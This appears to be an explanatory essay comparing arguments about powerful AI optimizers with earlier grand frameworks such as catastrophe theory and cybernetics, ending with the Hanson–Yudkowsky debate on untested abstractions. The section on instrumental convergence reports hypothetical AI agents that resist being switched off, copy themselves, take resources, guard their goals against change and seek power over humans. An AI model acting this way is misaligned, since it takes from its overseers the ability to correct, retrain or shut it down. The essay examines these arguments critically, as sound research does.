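# Do theories of powerful optimizers repeat the mistakes of earlier grand frameworks?

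## The claim that powerful optimizers behave alike

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), an optimizer is a system that steers its surroundings towards a narrow set of outcomes that rank high by some standard. Chess programs and natural selection are both optimizers. Several well-known arguments about AI start from the claim that all sufficiently powerful optimizers, whatever they are made of and whatever outcomes they favour, come to seek power, act as if maximizing a numerical score, and model the world around them. If this is true, we may be able to know something about how an AI system will behave before it exists and can be tested, just from knowing that it will be a good optimizer.

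The founders of cybernetics, general systems theory and catastrophe theory also looked for principles that would hold across many unrelated fields, and all three movements mostly promised more than they delivered. Whether theories of powerful optimizers repeat this mistake depends largely on their specific claims.

The usual argument that such advance knowledge is possible comes from chess. Someone playing against Stockfish 17, a program far stronger than any human, cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does, but they can predict with great confidence that it will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), extends the point to AI systems that act in the wider world. It argues that as a system becomes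 more capable, its steps become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had earlier made the same point in *Belief in Intelligence* with the example of a local friend driving a visitor to the airport. The visitor does not know the city and cannot predict the friend's turns, but knows before getting into the car that they will arrive. Most predictions are worked out from a starting point, as when an astronomer calculates the planets' later positions from their present ones. The visitor can predict the arrival without knowing where in the city the drive begins, because it is enough to know that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

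In both examples the observer knows the goal, but this may not be true with a future AI system. The general claims about powerful optimizers are therefore meant to hold even when the observer has no idea what the system is trying to achieve.

### The basic terms

In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how strongly a process optimizes. If *p* is the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, the process has exerted log₂(1/*p*) bits of optimization. For example, if random moves would produce a result as good as a chess program's only once in 1,024 games, the program has exerted 10 bits. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20. The measure requires a ranking of outcomes and a way of counting them, but no other information about the process.

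Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system somewhat differently, as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A tree fits the definition because it keeps growing upwards after someone strips off a piece of bark. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley fits only weakly, because a barrier on the slope is enough to stop it, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier.

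An agent, in the usual sense, is a system whose behaviour one can predict well by treating it as choosing actions to achieve goals. Stockfish is an agent within a game of chess, but the tree and the ball are not agents. The research group Dovetail also treats agents as a special type of optimization process, but warns that the terminology is not settled, and writers on AI risk often use "agent" and "optimizer" interchangeably. Most of the arguments below concern agents, even where their proponents refer to optimizers in general.

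In chess, an agent's policy gives a move, or probabilities for several moves, for every position on the board. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected utility maximizer picks the action with the highest average utility under its beliefs. Suppose a chess program values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. It must choose between a sharp move, which it expects to win six times in ten and lose the other four, and a quiet move that is certain to draw. The sharp move averages 0.6 and the quiet move 0.5, so it plays the sharp move. If it valued a draw at 0.7, it would play the quiet move, even though it would still rank the three outcomes in the same order. An agent that tries to lose every game can also be an expected utility maximizer, because the term implies nothing about which outcomes an agent values, as the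 philosopher Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. Reward functions are used in mathematical models of agents and in training. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for each win, and a learning procedure then adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. A trained system can end up with a different goal from the one its designers tried to reward. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) cites an agent from the machine learning literature that learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

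### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the first influential argument that agents with different goals will behave alike. *The Basic AI Drives* (posted in 2007, published in 2008) describes several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

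Omohundro's main example was a chess-playing robot. An ordinary chess program chooses only among legal moves, but he imagined a robot that could also act on the world outside the board and alter its own software. In his talk at the first AGI conference in March 2008, he predicted that such a robot, unless its designers took great care, would resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so futures in which it is off score very low by its own standard, and it will choose actions that make those futures less likely. The argument doesn't assume that the robot is hostile or fears death. Omohundro restated it in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), giving the robot the seemingly harmless goal of winning as many games as possible against good players.

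Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent agent might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the claim that such means would be useful from the claim that agents will pursue them, and both from the further claim that agents will pursue them far enough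 to disempower humanity.

Bostrom's argument about survival generalizes the chess robot example. If an agent has a goal that extends into the future, it can usually help achieve that goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence.

The argument that agents will preserve their goals is similar. An agent will work in the future for whatever final goals it has then, so if those goals change, its efforts will no longer serve its current ones. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books, which is a disaster by the agent's original goals. Bostrom thought goal preservation more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself and move between machines, so losing any one copy may matter little. The argument applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent revises its subgoals all the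 time. Both writers also listed exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt a new goal of keeping its promises, or of retaliating when harmed, because others will then treat it differently.

Bostrom argued that matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal once technology is good enough to convert them into whatever the agent needs. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent acquires. Suppose an agent wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still be slightly unsure of the count, so it has a reason to check, and then to check again. Each check helps less than the one before, but if nothing else the agent could do has higher expected utility, and acquiring resources doesn't interfere with anything it cares about, it will keep acquiring them so that it can keep checking.

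Bostrom made some qualifications of his own. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that nobody speaks of a human drive to fill out tax returns, although doing so helps people with very different aims stay out of trouble. He allowed that an agent among rivals of similar power might not find expansion worthwhile. He also thought one could use the thesis to predict that a superintelligent agent would pursue certain means, but not the particular actions it would take to pursue them.

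### Three general claims

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments contain or rely on three claims about powerful optimizers. Someone can consistently accept one and reject the others.

One claim is that powerful optimizers seek power, in the broad sense of the ability to achieve goals. Omohundro and Bostrom seldom used the word, but later writers use it to cover the means on their lists, since, as Tarsney observes, staying alive, holding resources and having good information all add to what an agent can do. In the argument for AI risk, this claim explains why a system with a harmless-looking goal might come into conflict with people. In the version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that Thorstad examines, it will become feasible by 2070 to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. On this argument, it will be much harder to build agents with the right aims than agents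 that merely look attractive to deploy. Some of the merely attractive agents will seek power over humans, and this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which would be a catastrophe. Convergence supports the step about seeking power most directly. It also supports the step about difficulty, because if power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal for which it does not.

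Another claim is that powerful optimizers maximize a utility function, or at least act as if they did. Omohundro supports it with a coherence argument, which holds that an agent whose choices do not fit a utility function can be led into a sure loss. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in New York, this person will travel to Memphis, then to Chicago, then back to New York, using up time and fuel on every leg without ending up better off by their own lights. Competition and natural selection act against such weaknesses only when somebody exploits them. Omohundro argued that an AI system able to rewrite itself would look for all of them in advance and remove those that did not take too many resources to fix. The argument for AI risk uses this claim to justify treating future systems as single-minded maximizers, such as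 the one that keeps counting its paperclips forever.

The remaining claim is that a powerful optimizer contains a world model, meaning information inside the agent from which one can predict how its environment responds to actions. Omohundro did not argue for this separately, but he relied on something close to it. The systems he describes protect their goals because they have some ability to model the future effects of their actions, and he expected virtually all of them to model themselves carefully before changing their own code. The claim matters to the argument for AI risk because an agent can act to avoid being switched off only if it can foresee that possibility and work out how to prevent it.

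### Why earlier frameworks come to mind

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) treats orthogonality and instrumental convergence as the two cornerstones of a single theory. The word "framework" is apt. A unifying framework is a set of concepts that its proponents say explains systems in many unrelated fields by the same laws, and the theory of optimizers covers a similar range. Flint's examples include a tree, a team of people building a house, and a few lines of code that calculate the square root of two.

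The claim also resembles earlier frameworks in its method, which sets aside the details of particular systems. Omohundro told his audience that he did not care what a system's goal was, or whether its designers had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because "the same kinds of pressures" would act on all of them. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, took a similar view of machines. According to *W. Ross Ashby's An Introduction to Cybernetics Notes*, a set of university reading notes on his textbook, Ashby studied ways of behaving rather than things, and held that a system's material was irrelevant. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy wanted laws for systems "irrespective of their particular kind", in a passage that Psych Web's *What is a General System Principle?* quotes.

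In each case the theorist drops the material details and reasons from an abstraction. This appeals to anyone interested in future AI because a conclusion that depends only on the abstraction will also hold for machines that do not exist yet. But the conclusion may be wrong if the theorist leaves out a detail that matters. People in the field have argued about this from early on. When the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 about how suddenly AI might advance, Hanson wrote a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy" and Yudkowsky wrote one called "Whence Your Abstractions?".

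There are three main views on whether the theory of optimizers is in the same position as its predecessors. Some think it is, because alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, rests on abstractions that nobody has properly tested. Others believe that optimization has deep laws, as heat and computation do, so theorists are not mistaken to ignore what an optimizer is made of. An intermediate view, one form of which Tarsney holds, is that instrumental convergence is real but may be of little help in predicting what a particular agent will do.

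## How earlier unifying frameworks overreached

Whether the theory of optimizers is in the same position as its predecessors depends partly on what went wrong with them. In the 1990s the science writer John Horgan grouped cybernetics, catastrophe theory, chaos theory and complexity theory together as "the four C's" and dismissed them as fads. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, reports that Horgan singled out catastrophe theory as the supreme example and treated a comparison to it as enough to refute another theory.

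Horgan's charge is mainly about popularity, but a sound theory can also become popular, as Darwin's did. To learn from the earlier frameworks, we need to know which mistakes their proponents made. Catastrophe theory is the best case to study, because it was based on a real theorem and its critics examined particular applications in detail.

### What Thom proved

The French mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory in the late 1960s and set it out in his 1972 book, *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis*. He had already won the Fields Medal for work in topology, but was now mainly interested in how similar cells in an embryo develop into specialized structures. According to Deakin (2006), in *History of Mathematics*, Thom believed that researchers in biology and the social sciences had been asking the wrong questions and should try to classify forms instead of measuring quantities.

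Catastrophe theory deals with systems that settle wherever some quantity, the potential, is at a local minimum, as a ball rolls into a dip and stays there. The internal variables give the state of the system, like the position of the ball. The control variables are outside conditions that change more slowly and alter the shape of the potential. A small change in these conditions can make a dip disappear, and the system then jumps to another one. Thom called such a jump a catastrophe, even if it does no harm.

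The most widely used pattern is the cusp, which has two control variables, *a* and *b*. Robbin (2013), in *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*, gives its potential for a single internal variable *u*:

V = *u*⁴/4 + *au*²/2 + *bu*

The system can rest only where the slope of V, *u*³ + *au* + *b*, is zero. If *a* is −3 and *b* rises slowly from −3, there is at first only one resting state, at about *u* = 2.1. A second dip in V appears when *b* passes −2, but the system stays in the old one, and *u* falls gradually to 1. When *b* passes 2, the old dip vanishes and *u* jumps from 1 to −2. The system jumps back, from −1 to 2, only when *b* has fallen past −2, a lag that mathematicians call hysteresis. If *a* is positive, there is only one resting state, and *u* changes smoothly as *b* changes.

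Thom's theorem gives the number of basic patterns of this kind. With two control variables, a smooth change of variables turns almost any potential, near a resting state, into one of three standard forms: an ordinary equilibrium with no jump, a fold (where a single dip appears or disappears), or a cusp. An arbitrarily small change in the potential removes any exception. With up to four control variables, there are seven types of catastrophe, including the fold and the cusp. Rosser gives the number as eleven for five control variables and infinite for more than five.

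The list is the same however many internal variables a system has. A system with billions of parts can therefore jump only in the same few ways as a system with one or two, provided that few conditions control it and it meets the theorem's other requirements. In a 1991 interview, available in English in Ferment Magazine, Thom said the theory's "cardinal merit (and the greatest scandal!)" was the claim to be independent of any substrate. Ashby had claimed much the same for his theory of machines, and Omohundro later did so for his argument about AI.

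The theorem's other requirements are strict, however. The system must have a potential and must keep moving downhill in it. A bowed violin string does not meet this requirement, because it settles into a repeating cycle of positions. The theorem also covers only the neighbourhood of a resting state. Because it allows any smooth change of variables, it gives no distances, times or units, so someone who knows only that a system has a cusp does not know when it will jump or how far.

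### Zeeman's models

Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, gave catastrophe theory its name and became its main promoter. In his 1976 Scientific American article *Catastrophe Theory*, he suggested that the theory's most important applications might be in biology and the social sciences, and that it could become a mathematical language for the "inexact" sciences.

His opening example was a dog that is both angry and afraid. Following the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, he proposed to measure anger by how far the dog opens its mouth and fear by how far it flattens its ears. Such a dog will probably attack or flee, and is least likely to do something in between. An attacking dog that becomes steadily more afraid keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly runs away, while a frightened dog that becomes steadily angrier keeps cowering and then suddenly attacks. To predict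 what the dog will do, one has to know its recent moods as well as its present one.

Zeeman also used a cardboard disk on a pivot and two rubber bands to build a machine that shows the same behaviour. One band ties the edge of the disk to a fixed point, and the experimenter moves the free end of the other. The disk mostly turns smoothly but sometimes swings right round. The potential is the energy in the rubber bands, and friction makes the disk settle where that energy is lowest, so the theorem clearly applies.

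No one knew of anything equivalent for dogs and people. Zeeman suggested that networks of neurons in the brain would provide it, but he conceded that his models of behaviour were descriptive and could not yet be called explanations. He also conceded that some brain activity is cyclic and that the seven catastrophes do not cover jumps between cycles.

In a war model developed with C. A. Isnard, Zeeman replaced the dog's emotions with threat and cost, and its behaviour with a nation's policy, which could range from surrender through negotiation to all-out attack. When threat and cost are both high, public opinion splits between doves and hawks, and few people want a compromise. The government keeps adjusting its policy to win more support, which takes the place of rolling downhill. In this model, a threatened nation may make concession after concession and then suddenly declare war. A nation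 already at war may escalate as its costs rise and then suddenly give up.

Zeeman's 1974 stock market model describes how fast share prices are rising or falling. Its two control variables are excess demand for shares and the proportion of the market held by speculators, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, while other investors buy what they think is undervalued. Prices respond smoothly to demand when there are few speculators, but when there are many, a small drop in demand can turn a rising market into a crash. Zeeman argued that markets recover more gradually than they crash because falling prices drive speculators away, so prices respond smoothly to demand again.

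Researchers in many fields took up catastrophe theory. Szpiro (2006), in *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*, mentions linguists who saw catastrophes in sound shifts, historians who saw them in revolutions, and traffic engineers who saw them in traffic jams. In a review excerpted in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*, the mathematician Stephen Smale noted that an announcement of a 1977 lecture by Zeeman quoted a claim that the theory was the most important development in mathematics since calculus. By then very few people had checked whether any of the social applications worked.

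### The critique of 1977 and 1978

The most influential critics of catastrophe theory were the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler, who attacked it together in 1977. In a preliminary critique, *Catastrophe Theory*, Sussmann (1976) acknowledged a "Popperian" bias, the view that a scientific theory should make claims that observations could refute. For this reason, he left out nearly all of Thom's applied work and concentrated on models in politics, sociology and economics.

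Sussmann and Zahler (1978) made the fullest version of the argument about social science in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, using the war model as their example. Zeeman had drawn a surface with a fold in it and labelled the two sides "attack" and "surrender". Sussmann and Zahler argued that the model's catastrophes only restate the fact that discontinuities exist, since people already knew that nations sometimes go to war suddenly after a long period of appeasement.

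Zeeman did try to get new predictions out of the cusp model. He listed five features that should occur together, including sudden jumps and hysteresis, and recommended that anyone who found one look for the other four. For fish that defend nests on coral reefs, he predicted that a fish fleeing an intruder would turn to fight only quite close to its nest, but that a fish chasing an intruder would give up farther out. A biologist could measure both distances. However, the prediction requires only that the fish has two stable ways of behaving and tends to stick with its current one. Simpler models have this property too, and Sussmann and Zahler maintained that better and simpler mathematical tools were available.

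They called the theorem "inherently uninformative for applications", and I think this criticism applies more generally than their others. Thom had proved that if a system meets certain conditions, its jumps take certain forms. Zeeman saw jumps and inferred a cusp. But nobody had shown that governments move downhill in a potential, or that only two factors control their policy, so the theorem gave the war model almost no support. The mathematics was correct, but readers took it as evidence about something it did not cover.

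The social models also relied on quantities that no one could measure independently. Threat and cost have no agreed units. In the stock market model, Zeeman found one of the two control variables difficult to identify, and said only that it "might be related" to how much stock speculators hold. He did produce numbers for his model of the riots at Gartree Prison in 1972, but they were not much better. He measured the prisoners' "alienation" by adding punishment to segregation, and their "tension" by adding sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. He then found a cusp in the resulting scatter of points. Rosser, who defends much of catastrophe theory, agrees that the variables were arbitrary and the statistics poor.

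The war model may also be hard to test. Zeeman noted that two equally strong nations with a similar spread of public opinion may behave in opposite ways, one growing more aggressive and the other more submissive. He counted this as an example of divergence, another of his five features. Divergence is a precise property in a mathematical model, but if nobody can measure where the two nations started, the model fits whether both become more aggressive, both become more submissive, or they move in opposite directions.

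Sussmann and Zahler overstated one of their objections to catastrophe theory. They argued that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so local data can never confirm the overall shape. As Rosser points out, this would rule out statistical tests of nonlinear models generally, not just catastrophe theory.

Thom came to agree with Zeeman's critics that the models had little practical value. In the 1991 interview he called the theory's rewards in applied science "meager" and said that one could not use Zeeman's models to make predictions. Where a modeller did have equations, as for nerve impulses in the squid, the catastrophe model was no longer needed. He still thought the theory helped people understand situations too complicated to analyse in other ways, and he had long held that its proper purpose was to classify analogies. Limiting the theory to these uses makes it much harder to refute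 but gives up most of what Zeeman had promised.

Thom's lack of interest in mechanisms also led him to misjudge biology. He clashed with Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, because he did not believe that the genetic code could explain how an embryo takes shape. He compared this belief to thinking that one can understand an unknown language by deciphering its alphabet. Deakin concludes that Crick was right. Thom had overlooked that some genes turn on and off at particular times, as instructions in a computer program run only under certain conditions, and that this is how the code directs development. Deakin adds that the life sciences may be too complicated for simple predictive models, in which case biologists will still need something like Thom's approach.

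### Did the rejection go too far?

*On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (Solving for Pattern, 2014) quotes the historian of science David Aubin, who wrote that hype carried catastrophe theory through the mid-1970s and that it died "in bitter controversies" by the end of the decade. According to Rosser, by 2003 no ambitious young economist would mention it except to ridicule it. Rosser accepts that there was a bubble and that many applications were bad, but he argues that economists then undervalued the theory as badly as they had once overvalued it.

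Rosser's main example is Zeeman's stock market model. Zahler and Sussmann had called it unscientific in 1977 because its speculators did not have rational expectations, meaning they did not make the best possible forecasts from the information they had. Rosser finds this objection ridiculous in retrospect. Economists' enthusiasm for rational expectations was near its peak at the time. In 1986 the economist Fischer Black suggested in a well-known address that some people trade on noise, and on October 19, 1987 the Dow Jones average fell 22 percent in a day. Models with several kinds of trader have since become common, and some of the papers presenting them cite Zeeman.

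Rosser is right that the critics rejected the model for a bad reason. Economists later took up its idea that a market becomes less stable as trend-followers make up more of it. But that idea doesn't depend on Thom's theorem, and Rosser acknowledges that few of the newer models use catastrophe theory explicitly. The model's recovery is therefore good evidence for Zeeman's view of traders, but it supports catastrophe theory only weakly.

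The framework has better evidence behind it in a few narrower applications. Rosser cites work by Tönu Puu and Martin Beckmann on regional trade, which meets all the theorem's conditions, and a 1986 study of Great Lakes trout that used a fold to work out how to keep catches high without causing a collapse. In a 2003 paper on lake pollution that doesn't mention catastrophe theory by name, Florian Wagener showed that the existence of a cusp described in Thom's book guarantees a threshold between two long-run outcomes. Rosser notes that the theory's reputation fell least among mathematicians, partly because they had never thought as highly of it.

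Aubin's *From Catastrophe to Chaos* uses a similar assessment by Thom, from 1991, as an epigraph. Thom said that the theory had failed in its ambitions but succeeded in practice, because most of his concepts had become standard tools for modellers.

### From cybernetics to the free-energy principle

When critics first attacked catastrophe theory in 1977, Thom worried that it could "have the same fate as cybernetics", in a phrase Rosser quotes from Aubin. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had launched cybernetics in 1948 as a single science of control and communication in animals and machines. Its main idea was feedback, by which a system compares its results with a target and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. Ashby extended it into a general theory of machines and later co-wrote the good regulator theorem, which still appears in arguments about AI. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his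 online notebook *Cybernetics* (1996), judged that the field had dissolved into other sciences. He argued that control works quite differently in animals and machines, and that neither is much like control in societies. Specialists already knew the kind of thing all three share, such as "you must have an information channel", and it predicts little about any of them. Feedback survived, along with about a dozen other useful ideas and pieces of mathematics, and cybernetics helped to start cognitive science. In 2021 Shalizi decided that he had been a little harsh, because he had been too optimistic in assuming that people had absorbed these ideas wherever they were useful.

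Bertalanffy's general systems theory had even wider ambitions. One of his examples was exponential growth, which describes both a colony of bacteria and the number of scientific publications. The same equation fits both because each grows in proportion to its current size, but it does not explain why either grows at the rate it does, or when it will stop. The philosopher Roger Buck objected in 1956 that a concept of "system" broad enough to cover everything is empty. Shalizi, in *General Systems Theory* (1997), found many interesting early articles in the yearbook of the Society for General Systems Research, especially some of Ashby's, but nothing resembling a general theory of systems. In 2024 he added that he should have distinguished this philosophizing more clearly from the control engineering and large computing projects of the same period, which also used the word "systems". Some of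 Bertalanffy's more specific work has lasted, such as his equation for how fish grow, which fisheries scientists still use.

Information theory is different, because its central results are among the most successful in engineering. In 1948 Claude Shannon defined a measure of information and proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that at any rate below it one can send messages with as few errors as one likes. He deliberately left meaning out of the measure. Psychologists, biologists, linguists and economists nevertheless adopted it within a few years, often hoping it would explain meaning or thought. In a one-page editorial in 1956, "The Bandwagon", Shannon warned that the subject's reputation had outgrown its achievements, and that a few exciting words such as "information" and "entropy" would not solve everyone's problems. He expected some of the concepts to prove useful in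 other fields, but only after slow work on hypotheses and experiments in each one, and this is largely what happened. Shalizi's example is *Spikes*, a book on how neurons encode signals. People would once have hailed it as a masterpiece of cybernetics, but he regards it as just good neuroscience that uses some tools from information theory.

Disputes about power laws are more statistical. A quantity follows a power law if the share of cases of size *k* is proportional to *k* raised to some fixed negative power, which makes very large cases rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In a history of complex systems on petterhol.me, the network scientist Petter Holme describes physicists in the 1990s making ever bolder claims for self-organized criticality, a class of models that generate power laws, on the grounds that "details don't matter". Around 2000, network scientists began a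 similar search for general laws, and many came to believe that the number of links per node typically follows a power law. Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested this on nearly 1,000 networks in "Scale-free networks are rare" (2019) and found that only about 4 percent met their strongest standard. For most networks, a log-normal distribution, which arises when many random factors multiply together, fitted as well or better. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied the same year that real data are never perfectly clean, and that power laws are much less rare if they only have to hold for the largest values. In 2021 Matteo Serafino and colleagues examined about 200 networks and attributed many of the apparent failures to the networks' limited size, though not in most transport or social networks. Highly connected hubs are real, and some networks probably follow power laws, but for years researchers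 counted a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot as support for one explanation without checking whether others fitted equally well.

The free-energy principle is still in dispute. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the 2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended it to anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. He argues that such a system behaves as if it were minimizing free energy, an upper limit on how improbable its sensations are under an implicit model of their causes. One objection is that an animal could avoid all surprises by sitting in a dark room. Friston replies that animals expect light and food, so the dark room would surprise them. This is consistent, but the principle would fit an animal that stayed in the dark just as well, since one could say that it expected darkness. Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the principle, which he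 compares to the principle of least action in physics, and says scientists should instead test the particular models they build with it. Takuya Isomura and colleagues did so in 2023, using one to predict how cultured rat neurons would change as they learned to tell two hidden signals apart. How widely the principle applies is less certain. In 2022 Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that, in a simple class of linear systems, some of its key assumptions hold only under narrow conditions. In 2025 Conor Heins and colleagues built AXIOM, a program based on the related theory of active inference that learns simple video games within 10,000 steps. If it had failed, its designers would have had to change the program but could have kept the principle.

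The mistakes in these cases give six warning signs:

1. Overread theorem: people take a correct result to show more about the world than it proves, as with Thom's classification and the war model.
2. Unmeasured quantity: nobody can measure the central variable independently of the theory, as with "alienation" at Gartree.
3. Fits every outcome: supporters can redescribe whatever happens in the framework's terms, as with the dark room.
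4. Untested rivals: a pattern counts as support although nobody has ruled out simpler explanations, as with many power laws.
5. No new predictions: the framework restates known facts and predicts nothing that people did not already expect, as with much of cybernetics and general systems theory.
6. Adoption before testing: the framework spreads through prestige or excitement faster than anyone checks it, as Shannon complained in 1956.

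## The view that alignment theory rests on untested abstractions

Critics accused AI risk theorists of relying on untested abstractions well before language models existed. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky in late 2008 was about which concepts to use to think about a single AI system that improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson preferred concepts from growth economics, and Yudkowsky preferred the concept of optimization. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

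### Hanson's case

Yudkowsky had argued that nothing in history was similar enough to a self-improving AI for analogies to be useful. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson replied that people understand new things through abstractions, which leave out some details to emphasize others. To judge whether a hammer is safe to hold up in a lightning storm, one only needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity. A hammer and a mask with the same texture and colours are alike for someone decorating a wall, but not for someone packing a toolbox. Hanson held that no similarity is deep or superficial in itself, and that an abstraction should be judged by how useful it is for the purpose at hand.

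Hanson thought growth economics offered useful abstractions for thinking about AI. Economists study systems whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge and which sometimes start growing much faster, as he believed happened when humans, farming and industry arrived. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing these concepts on real cases, but nobody had done the same for Yudkowsky's concept of optimization.

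Two weeks later, in "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson turned this into a general rule. Abstractions are so easy to invent, he argued, that people should first try a new one on things they already know a lot about, because far is "just the wrong place to try new things". If an astronomer proposes a new kind of matter to explain the vast voids in the distant universe, the next step is to ask where someone might find or make that matter nearby. A theory of how Einstein had his insights should also work for ordinary insights, which offer far more cases to check.

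Hanson had opened the debate with a case that looks a lot like the feedback loop people fear in AI. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. Yudkowsky thought AI differed from Engelbart's project in how quickly a system's output improves the system itself.

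### Yudkowsky's replies

In "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky objected that anyone who puts brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category has nearly assumed the conclusion. He noted that we can predict Socrates will die after drinking hemlock either because other people have died from it or because we know that a chemical in it disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles. Someone who knew the mechanism could make the prediction without ever having seen a poisoning. Yudkowsky thought that predictions about AI should rest on this kind of causal reasoning.

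One reader commented under *Whence Your Abstractions?* that "optimization process" was as broad a concept as Hanson's. A further problem with the hemlock example is that people can predict the effect of an unfamiliar poison because chemists have studied so many other molecules. Causal reasoning can work in new cases, but only if people have tested its components on old ones, which is close to what Hanson was asking for.

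Yudkowsky built his own argument from rates of progress, which he compared to the returns on a bond that pays $10 a year. An investor who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, and the total grows linearly. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the total *y* grows in proportion to itself, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives an exponential curve. Similarly, he argued, natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating rate, while human brains, which hardly changed, had improved technology roughly exponentially. If an AI redesigned its own mind, the technology being improved would also be the mind improving it. Yudkowsky concluded that the AI's progress would either fizzle out or explode, because anything in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

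He accepted that nobody could solve such equations for a real AI, so his predictions were only qualitative. Hanson compared the argument to a bad business plan, in which a start-up surveys many possible models of demand, finds that nearly all of them give either very slow or very fast growth, and presents itself as a great investment because fast growth would be so profitable. But the models someone can write down are weak evidence of how often such growth happens.

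"Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky's most effective reply, argued that data that fit one abstraction usually fit several others. For example, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled at regular intervals. The doubling could depend on elapsed time, growing investment, or the amount of thought researchers have put in. All three explanations fit the past equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if the researchers themselves ran on the latest chips, so an abstraction can pass every test under familiar conditions and still fail in the case that matters.

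He found an example in growth economics itself. In one well-known model, people create new ideas by combining old ones, perhaps three at a time, so 100 ideas allow 161,700 combinations. But the economists used only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Growth data could support that conclusion without supporting the claim about combinations. Zeeman's war model has a similar gap, since nothing known about wars required a cusp.

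Yudkowsky also asked how many changes someone can make to a vetted model before it counts as a new one. Hanson had written a paper applying a standard growth model to machine workers that became cheaper over time but never thought faster than humans. Hanson answered that the simplest models treat labour as a single quantity, which already combines the number of workers with their speed. Yudkowsky objected that having a hundred times as many researchers is not equivalent to having the same number work for a hundred times as long. In that answer, Hanson explained his choice of model but did not say when a changed model stops being vetted.

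Someone who follows Hanson's rule will accept fewer bad theories but may also fail to predict an event with no precedent. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only abstractions that were testable before humans existed, and Hanson conceded that some observers might not have been able to.

None of this shows that Yudkowsky's abstractions were better. He argued that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns, and one of his main pieces of evidence was that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Hanson considered this evidence far from sufficient.

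Yudkowsky's theory did make claims that events could contradict, and he listed some outcomes that would count against him. The results have been mixed. He thought it fairly unlikely that programmers would use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it remained unable to improve itself, and wrote that this would be "a hit against me to some degree". Large language models developed in much this way for several years. He also doubted that anyone could build an AI that did biology research at a human level but could not learn many other jobs, whereas he took Hanson to expect a large population of specialized AIs. The generality of today's leading models favours Yudkowsky on this point.

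### How to vet an abstraction

Hanson later wrote in *Vet Abstractions* that his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they fail to vet their abstractions. He believes that educated people trust abstractions too much because they gain more status by using them fluently than by noticing when they fail. In his view, academics at least challenge and refine the abstractions they teach, while informal communities, including the "rationalists" among whom many AI risk arguments developed, are unusually fond of abstractions and test them less.

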